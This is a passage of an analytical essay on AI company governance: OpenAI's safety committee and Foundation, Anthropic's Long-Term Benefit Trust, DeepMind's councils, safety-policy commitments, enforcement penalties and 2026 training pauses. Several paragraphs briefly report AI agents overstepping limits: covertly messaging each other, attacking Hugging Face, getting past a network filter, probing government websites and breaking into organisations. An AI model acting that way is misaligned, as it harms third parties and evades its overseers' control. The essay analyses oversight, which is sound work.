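The board also had trouble learning what the company was doing. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that they were not confident they were informed well enough to make decisions (Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the whole board was extremely concerned that nobody consulted it before ChatGPT's release (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

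These witnesses were on bad terms with Altman or close to Musk, who owns a rival company. The jury found Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whose account was true. Still, several people who worked at the top of the company described the same problem, and a board can't use its power over a launch if it only hears about it afterwards.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the way companies with social aims gradually give them up. They had in mind a listed company with many small shareholders. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders more than the market price because it plans to raise profits by polluting. A shareholder would gain $5,000 by selling. She would pay $50,000 to prevent the pollution if the choice were hers alone, but there is only a one in 10,000 chance that her shares decide the outcome. She therefore feels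 only about $5 worth of responsibility for the pollution, and she sells. Directors who expect shareholders to sell have the company pollute first, to keep the bidder away.

The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this protected the companies from the wrong people. Both gave large stakes to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who would share in the profits and whose work or computers the company couldn't do without. Superstakeholders have more leverage than ordinary shareholders, who can only vote or sell. OpenAI's staff could leave, and Altman had said that the company's work would be paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft had this leverage in November 2023 without a seat on the board.

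The chapter acknowledges that its account of what happened inside OpenAI is speculative. Owning equity also doesn't determine what staff want, since hundreds of them signed July's letter asking for tools to slow development. But the theory depends only on most staff siding with growth when a safety decision threatens the entire value of their shares.

One proposed remedy is to pay staff in shares whose number depends on whether the company meets safety goals over three years. Someone has to measure safety, however, and research on similar schemes for environmental and social goals found that executives nearly always hit the targets. A danger that appears after ten years also wouldn't affect shares that vest in three. Another remedy is to pay more in cash, which is hard for start-ups, according to the chapter. This is easier for Anthropic, which has plenty of cash, although a rival offering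 equity might still attract its staff.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard make nearly the opposite criticism in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They object to letting self-appointed "mission guardians" decide how much of the investors' profit to give up. According to the abstract on LexBlog, the only earlier example they found was at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it, and they conclude that the guardians there hurt investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. One ice-cream company is weak evidence about AI companies, but they are right that independence from investors doesn't give anyone good judgement.

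The evidence better supports a milder view. Charitable foundations control many large companies in Europe, and research cited in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds that these companies are fairly profitable. They seem to keep to their mission best when the foundation's directors are somewhat separate from the company's managers and think of themselves as the company's owners.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

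Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This lets them delay a model at shareholders' expense, but doesn't require them to.

Only shareholders, not the public, can sue if directors strike the balance badly. They need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's listing price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so an employee with a large vested holding might qualify. Such an employee would probably lose, because courts rarely second-guess directors who took care and had no conflict of interest. An ordinary company's directors have much the same freedom, so some scholars think the legal form adds little.

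### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The first members included Altman and several senior staff, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. That September the company replaced them with four directors, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and said the committee and the full board could delay a release (The Decoder).

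The committee gained firmer backing in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its new structure. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The undertakings that OpenAI gave the two officials also include the following, as the campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) set out:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.
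- The committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safeguards, including a halt to a model's release.
- Its chair sits only on the Foundation's board but can observe the company's board meetings.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs.
- Within a year, at least one more director must sit only on the Foundation's board.

The mission rule is stricter than the balancing Delaware law normally requires, but it still leaves room for commercial arguments. Although a director can't oppose a delay because it would cost shareholders $400 million, she can argue that OpenAI needs the $400 million to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that staying ahead serves the mission. A director who sincerely believes this can follow the rule exactly and still approve what shareholders want.

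Until September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the two boards had far less of the separation that seems to help foundation-owned companies. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. Then Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee. He can observe the company's board but not vote on it, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement for a second separate director. Christiano promptly wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*).

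The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff. They presumably rely on the company's experts, whom the company can reorganise as it likes. In 2026 OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, having already dissolved two other safety teams (The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Kolter testified that other teams had taken on some of the work of the two dissolved earlier, and about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported. But if the committee gets all its information from the company, it may not learn about risks the company has missed.

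In May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but didn't grasp what it meant. In late June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about this. A veto over releases wouldn't have helped, because the models were still in testing. The committee's remit also covers development, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines what the committee must approve.

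An attorney general can act when a charity's directors don't. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the state's agreement, sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

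Anthropic gives its outside power to a trust instead of a charity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who choose their own successors. It holds a single Class T share that earns no money and can't be sold, so the trustees gain nothing from a launch. The share lets them elect and remove directors, but they can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

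The Trust can choose only three of the seven directors by itself, although press accounts usually say that it elects a majority of the board. Shareholders elect another three, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections through a company called Founder LLC (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). The Trust nominates the seventh director, but the appointment also needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control (HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects nominating committees to have independent directors, but it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder, and the Trust counts as one (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

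Suppose the Trust's three directors want to remove the chief executive and the founders' three don't. If removal takes four votes, the seventh director, whom both sides had to accept, decides. If the seventh director is absent and the others split 3–3 over a launch, it goes ahead when managers can launch unless the board votes to stop them, but not when they need the board's approval.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. They have the most to gain from a higher share price, although the founders also chose to create the Trust. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

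It isn't clear who would act if the trustees were too lax. Anthropic's legal advisers have said the company and some large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who hurt profits but would be unlikely to sue them for allowing a profitable risk.

Anthropic's listing brought in public investors without giving them control. Its cloud suppliers and other strategic partners get shares that generally carry no vote, which formally protects the board from them. But the company has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing, and a supplier with that much leverage can pressure a board without votes, as Microsoft did. In October 2026, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell,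 a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, so they too depend on what the staff tell them.

### Google DeepMind's search for independence

DeepMind's founders wanted outside oversight before OpenAI existed. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never published the members' names. *The Economist*'s sister magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that an agreement from the time of the sale would put such a board in control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. The founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, like those some nonprofits use. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to *The Wall Street Journal*.

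Two other, more open experiments were short-lived. DeepMind's health business had a panel of outside reviewers that published reports on it, but the panel ended after Google took over the business. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and closed it about a week later, after staff protested against one of its members.

The safety bodies DeepMind describes today are internal. Senior executives lead its Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and products, and the co-founder Shane Legg leads a council on the risks of artificial general intelligence. Their members know the models well and can hear about problems early. But they work for the company, so a researcher who brought them a worrying test result would still be reporting to managers. No outside body appoints the members or can protect them if they refuse a launch.

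### Has any of them stopped a model?

The best evidence that OpenAI's safety committee has used its power, and survived doing so, is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody at the company had resisted. Six months earlier, he had declined to say whether it had ever held up a release (The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*).

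But he didn't say when the delays happened, how long they lasted or which models they affected. He had chaired the committee since September 2024, so both delays could have happened before 2026. A three-month delay to a flagship model would be much stronger evidence of independence than a three-day delay to finish paperwork. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the dates and lengths.

Public accounts attribute the better-known delays of 2026 to management. OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August because its own safety framework required it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI describes the pauses in training and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as its own, and says the safety committee "may" oversee such decisions. The committee might have pressed for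 the delays privately, but nothing public shows that it did.

No public record shows Anthropic's Trust, its board's safety committee or either of DeepMind's councils delaying a release or a training run in 2026. The Trust could have had an effect without leaving a record, by choosing directors who ask harder questions or by making executives more careful about what they propose. But a company with cautious managers and a powerless board would look the same from outside. To tell the two situations apart, we would need a case in which the board stopped managers who wanted to go ahead.

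### Designing a board that can say no

In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier divide board design into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Each choice has several reasonable options, but a good decision on one can't make up for a bad decision on another. OpenAI's old board, for example, had too little information despite its strong legal position. DeepMind's councils probably have the information they need, but they have no independent legal position.

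The board should be responsible for large training runs and internal use as well as releases, and its decisions should bind the company. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board that could only advise. In 2022 most of the board voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers, and the company soon announced that it would develop such drones anyway. It took nine members resigning to get Axon to pause the project, and those members were then no longer on the board to object to the next plan.

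A lack of resources is the cheapest problem to fix. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, 40 investigators, engineers and lawyers working only for the board would cost about $50 million a year, less than 0.1% of the company's revenue. These staff could read test results directly and talk to the researcher without her manager present. The White House accord also calls for companies to have a board committee, but they could easily set one up without such staff, and it would then be easy to mislead.

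A board is more likely to survive if it can take a milder step than dismissing the chief executive. Dismissing Altman threatened the whole value of the staff's shares and gave them a person to rally around. Delaying one model by a month does neither, which may be why Kolter's committee met no resistance. The board should also publish its reasons on the day it acts, leaving out only real secrets, so that staff don't have to choose between an executive they know and directors who won't explain themselves.

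A company could also reduce the danger from its suppliers in advance. Its cloud contracts could forbid a supplier from hiring the company's staff in bulk, or cutting off its servers, for six months after the board stops a model. The supplier might want a better price in return, and some courts might refuse to enforce the limit on hiring. But without such a promise, a supplier could again offer the whole staff jobs within three days.

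## Commitments that bind the company

A clause in a cloud contract lets someone else enforce a company's promise, but most of the safety promises AI companies have made are less binding. They appear in frontier safety policies, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, pauses or limits. The researcher's limit of 10 successes in 100 attempts would come from such a policy. If the company reliably kept to it, her result would delay the launch without her having to risk anything.

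A company can mean a promise like this and still break it, because it benefits from the promise long before it has to keep it. A pledge to pause attracts idealistic recruits and reassures politicians as soon as the company announces it. The company doesn't have to pause until years later, when it has a model capable enough to be dangerous. By then the recruits have already joined, customers would probably pay more for that model than for any earlier one, and rivals may be about to release something similar. Economists call this problem time inconsistency: the plan that looked best in advance no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out.

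### What makes a promise hold

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people can hold themselves to promises they will later want to break. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he explained that an army might burn the bridge behind it to show the enemy that its soldiers can't retreat and will fight. In a 1984 lecture he described a Denver clinic that treated cocaine addiction. A patient could write a letter confessing to the addiction and leave it with the clinic. One doctor's letter asked the state medical board to revoke his licence. The clinic then tested the patient at random times and posted the letter if a test found cocaine.

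An AI company generally tests its own model, decides whether the model has crossed a limit, and can rewrite the limit. The doctor, by contrast, couldn't take back his letter when he had a craving, and someone else ran his tests and decided whether he had passed.

A company that cared only about its own interests would keep a promise if

C < p × F + R

C is the cost of keeping the promise, p is the chance that someone able to punish a breach finds out about it, F is the penalty, and R is what the company expects to lose because customers trust it less and staff leave.

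Suppose keeping the promise means a delay that costs $100 million, roughly a week at the $400 million a month used earlier, and the chance of detection if the company breaks it is 50%. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, sets a maximum fine of $1 million for each violation of a company's own safety policy. The expected fine is therefore $0.5 million, so the expected cost of lost trust and staff would have to be $99.5 million to match the cost of the delay. If customers and staff react only when they find out about the violation, their reaction would have to cost the company $199 million.

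That is possible. At the $20 million per specialist assumed earlier, ten resignations after the breach became public would be enough. But the fine itself adds almost nothing. It would matter more if a court counted many violations in one launch, though it would take 200 for the expected fine to equal the cost of the delay. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that what legally counts as a violation is still unclear.

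The test is deliberately pessimistic, since managers often keep promises simply because they gave their word. But outsiders need to know what happens when that isn't enough, and a promise that passes the test would hold even if a less scrupulous chief executive took over.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team, co-led by Jan Leike, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team after Leike left the following May. Jeremy Kahn then reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and, as quoted in Fortune (2025), that he had been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership" before he left.

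The wording made a breach hard to prove. The team could have received 5% in each of the four years or almost nothing until the last one, so ten months in, the company could still say there was time. The pledge covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that computing power had tripled every year, the pledged amount would have been 6.7% of the total after one year and 2.2% after two. The promise should therefore have become easier to keep as the company grew, but by Kahn's account OpenAI wasn't on course to keep it.

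OpenAI faced no fine for breaking the pledge, and outsiders couldn't see how it divided its chips. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's growing number of users needed the same chips, which made the pledge harder to keep. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI ever decided to break it. Managers could have turned down requests week after week because a product needed the chips, without any single refusal breaking a four-year promise. If OpenAI had pledged to deliver a stated amount every three months and publish the figures, the first missed delivery would have been obvious.

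### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

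Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone. The company also argued that it could not achieve some of the safeguards it would need for more powerful models alone, and that governments had not stepped in. The first argument has some force. On the invented figures used earlier, a careful company that dropped out of the race would raise the overall risk of disaster from 7% to 10%.

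Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he understood the change but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". A company with a big lead loses little by pausing, so the old pledge mattered most when a rival was close behind, which is the situation the new policy exempts. Anthropic's leaders also judge for themselves whether their lead is significant, and a great deal of money depends on their answer.

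Anthropic at least made the change openly, so staff and critics could object, which is better than leaving the pledge in place and ignoring it. But if a company can withdraw a promise by publishing a new document, the promise is closer to a statement of its current intentions. Smaller changes can come at convenient times too. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard.

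The narrower standard may have been more sensible. Stelling and colleagues found that several policies had become weaker without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a record of what changed and why.

### Permission to follow rivals down

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covers the situation Kaplan described. If another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

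Suppose every company starts with the researcher's limit of 10 successes in 100. One company releases a model that succeeds 12 times, and the others raise their limits to match. If each later round also raises the limit by a fifth, it reaches about 25 after five rounds in total, although no company made a large change or broke its own policy.

Such clauses are reasonable to defend when the danger is misuse. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second company prevents little harm by withholding the same help. The defence is much weaker when the danger is losing control of a model, because a rival's escaped model doesn't make another company's any safer, and two uncontrolled models are worse than one. A safety policy could allow a company to relax its commitments on misuse but not those on loss of control.

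### Low scores

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and nine more joined them later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. The average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

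A company might protect its weights well but say little about it to avoid helping thieves, so a score of zero doesn't prove that it did nothing. But outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its promise, and a promise they can't check has a p close to zero in the test.

The safety policies scored even lower. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

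Much of the trouble was vague language. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", often without saying who had the final decision. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. If the company's policy said only that it would avoid "severe" risk, the researcher's 12 successes in 100 would not break any rule.

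A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so a lot of the shortfall isn't due to a lack of ideas. Still, it may be unfair to compare companies in a young field with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. The scores measure what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. A company could also improve its record of keeping promises by making fewer or vaguer ones, so a high compliance score means little without a score for the promises themselves.

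### The pauses of 2026

AI companies slowed down several times in 2026, although the test suggests that companies facing such small fines would rarely do so. OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August, paused some of its training for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run of that type until 28 August. In late September it paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests in August and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

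A prior rule probably mattered most in the slowdown of Astra. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, and its framework already required stronger safeguards while developing models at that level. The company had written this rule before it knew how much money following it would put at risk. But OpenAI also decided for itself whether the rule applied, and it did so a few weeks after its models had attacked Hugging Face, when it would have been hard to defend saying that Astra was below the "Critical" level.

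The other training pauses look more like reactions to incidents. OpenAI's two-week pause followed the Hugging Face attack. The Press Trust of India tied the September pause to an agent that got past a network filter during training on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Anthropic announced its August pause a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies had had safety policies for more than two years, and no training pause of this kind appears in the public record before the incidents.

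OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that a company will give up revenue, because OpenAI had a finished product and a release month. The model's poor test results, including on whether it stayed within the limits it was given, may be enough to explain the decision. But OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether it would have decided the same way if Coxon had not resigned that month. No public document connects the decision to the OpenAI employees who had signed the July letter.

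On 30 November Dario Amodei said Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. He said no safety or security incident had caused this latest delay and that Anthropic had acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others are due to follow.

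If the six weeks pushed back the eventual launch by the same amount, they would cost about $560 million at the invented rate. Investors didn't seem to mind. The shares rose by more than 8% that day, though other AI shares also moved. Shareholders may now value a reputation for caution, or they may expect Anthropic to lose nothing because its rivals are slowing down too. Amodei announced the delay in an essay asking Congress for new laws, so public and political pressure may have contributed to it even if no incident did.

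Robinson, who left OpenAI after its August pauses, told the journalist Ezra Klein that the company kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while it went on training and deploying them, according to Infobae. He described the pace inside as frenetic even as Altman was agreeing in public that the industry should slow down. OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks, so the company could have paused and still worked at a frenetic pace the rest of the time. These cases are decent evidence that AI companies will accept a short delay when a danger has just become apparent. There is no comparable case of a company stopping for six months over a danger that had not yet caused an incident, while a rival carried on.

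### What breaking a promise costs

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed it but argued that the public could be in danger if even one company backed out of a voluntary commitment.

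State laws go further by making companies follow policies they wrote themselves. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety policy, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill before it passed, saying that AI was advancing too fast to wait for agreement in Washington. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this approach, including in proposals for a federal law.

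A weakness of this approach is that SB 53 lets a company change its policy without anyone's permission. If the change is important, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore raise the researcher's limit from 10 to 15 and then launch the model in full compliance. Staff, customers and journalists could still react to the published change, which adds something to R but nothing to F.

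The European Union's AI Act imposes duties that a company can't rewrite. Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $68 billion, so the largest fine would be about $2 billion.

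A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have allowed larger penalties in a different way, through fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The table compares these penalties with the $100 million cost of the delay, still assuming a 50% chance of detection and one violation.

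| Commitment | Who can enforce it | Largest fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody | None | $0 |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $0.5 million to $1.5 million |
| June 2026 federal draft | Federal government | $1 million a day | $15 million for a 30-day breach |
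| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue | About $1 billion |

Only the European fine is larger than the cost of the delay. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but at these odds a fine of $200 million, or 0.3% of revenue, would be enough to outweigh that cost. A three-month delay at $400 million a month would cost $1.2 billion, so a company that cared only about money might still risk even the maximum fine.

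### Who may stop a company

A power to halt a model is a much stronger commitment device than a fine, because a company can pay a fine and still go ahead. Companies are therefore more likely to resist it. On 16 October 2026 Politico published the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the results and submit to independent evaluation. It also sets out who could stop a dangerous model, and most of the argument has been about that provision.

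The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, only the Commerce Department could request a halt, and a federal judge in Washington, D.C., would have to order it. According to Wiblin, the government would also have to prove that no milder measure would work. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

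The draft would also override state requirements on publishing safety plans, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These requirements make up most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Another clause appeared to take away the states' power to halt a model, but a drafting error left it with no effect. In October, eight states suing OpenAI were asking a court to stop the company from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. Without the error, the clause might have put such requests in doubt.

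Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said Anthropic's draft AI bill made him "viscerally angry" and argued it would leave people less protected than existing law does. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won out over its safety concerns. Both compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July that would give the government stronger powers to write rules and shut models down.

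A repeat of the Hugging Face attack might not meet the threshold, because the attack didn't kill anyone or cause $1 billion in damage. Waiting until a risk is imminent also makes little sense when the possible harm is much larger than the cost of stopping. If a month's halt costs $400 million and the harm would be $10 billion, the halt is worthwhile if it has more than a 4% chance of preventing that harm. Wiblin doubted that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the next year would clearly count as "present or impending", the draft's wording.

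Anthropic's conduct in this dispute also bears on how far its own promises can be trusted. In June it said that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than that framework and in places weaker than existing state law. If he is right, Anthropic moved away from a published condition within about four months, in a document it hadn't meant the public to read.

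### Anthropic's defence and its revision

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. He said the damage thresholds came from California's law and that the draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. He argued that a court should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model could be abused, but that the standard shouldn't be so high that the power was never used. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that covering internal use was a big improvement. He rejected most of the rest, and thought the government should be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court later.

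The worry about abuse is plausible. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and in June it ordered the company to restrict foreign access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic had to suspend them for nearly three weeks. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock also said that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit these powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly.

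Distrust of one president is a reason to divide the power among more officials. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, so that a hostile or indifferent Commerce Secretary couldn't decide everything. Judges would still have to approve each halt. The draft instead limited the federal government and appeared to limit the states too.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI asked for federal law to override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework described how to override state law in far more detail than how to measure risk, define thresholds or set up the bodies that would assess models.

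Within days of the leak, Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the part of the bill on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its offer to give states a say over shutdown mechanisms was slightly odd, because it had earlier opposed one such mechanism. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reported that, in a letter to the governor dated 15 October, the company opposed any requirement to build "kill switches" that shut down a whole model and preferred narrower steps, such as disabling a single agent.

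Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the training delay. He now wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run mandatory tests, which answers Bullock's complaint that the draft didn't require evaluators to be licensed. The law could also block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety. These are principles, and a bill would still have to settle who can go to court and what they must prove.

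So public criticism moved Anthropic a long way in about six weeks, which suggests that the loss of trust in the test can be large enough to matter. In the essay, Amodei also says the law should make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. On its own, Anthropic plans to try 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of that. The difference is understandable, because waiting puts a company at much less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to wait too, but it also shows why a voluntary promise is a poor substitute for a law, even at a company that is asking for the law.

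### When people game the rules

Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework, doubts that laws and policies are the heart of the problem. He wrote in his resignation essay that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws", and that AI companies need a different culture. Mowshowitz drew a stronger conclusion from the essay, that no reasonable set of rules can withstand people determined to game them.

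The researcher's company could get around its limit in several ways without breaking it. Managers could choose a stricter grader, so that fewer answers count as successes. They could test an early version of the model and launch a later one, or call the launch a "preview" if the policy covers only full releases. Mowshowitz records that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now regrets helping to popularise iterative deployment. Brundage thinks it became an excuse for releasing products with flaws the company already knew about. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the approach had been a huge success, because the industry learned from it where the dangers lay.

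Culture affects both p and R. If staff are afraid to report a breach, p falls, and if few of them would leave over it, R falls too. But a large penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. With the maximum European fine of about $2 billion, the chance of detection could drop from 50% to about 5% before breaking the promise became cheaper than accepting the $100 million delay. With California's $1 million fine, breaking it would be cheaper even if detection were certain. Robinson's objection is therefore much stronger against the American rules that companies face today than against rules with serious penalties.

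Penalties don't help when managers can game a rule without breaking it, because there is no breach to detect. Someone outside the company would need to choose the grader and decide which version of the model to test. Managers would then have fewer opportunities to game the rule, whatever their culture.

Robinson's own examples also suggest that culture and rules depend on each other. Nuclear plants and busy airports are among the most heavily regulated workplaces. Their staff learned to report problems in organisations where a regulator could close the plant or ground the aircraft. Boeing's in-house certifiers show that regulation isn't sufficient, but an AI company can't adopt an airport's culture simply by deciding to. Managers would have to reward people for delays, year after year, while competitors shipped their models sooner. They are more likely to do that if the law makes competitors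 wait as well.

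## Whistleblower law and outside evaluators

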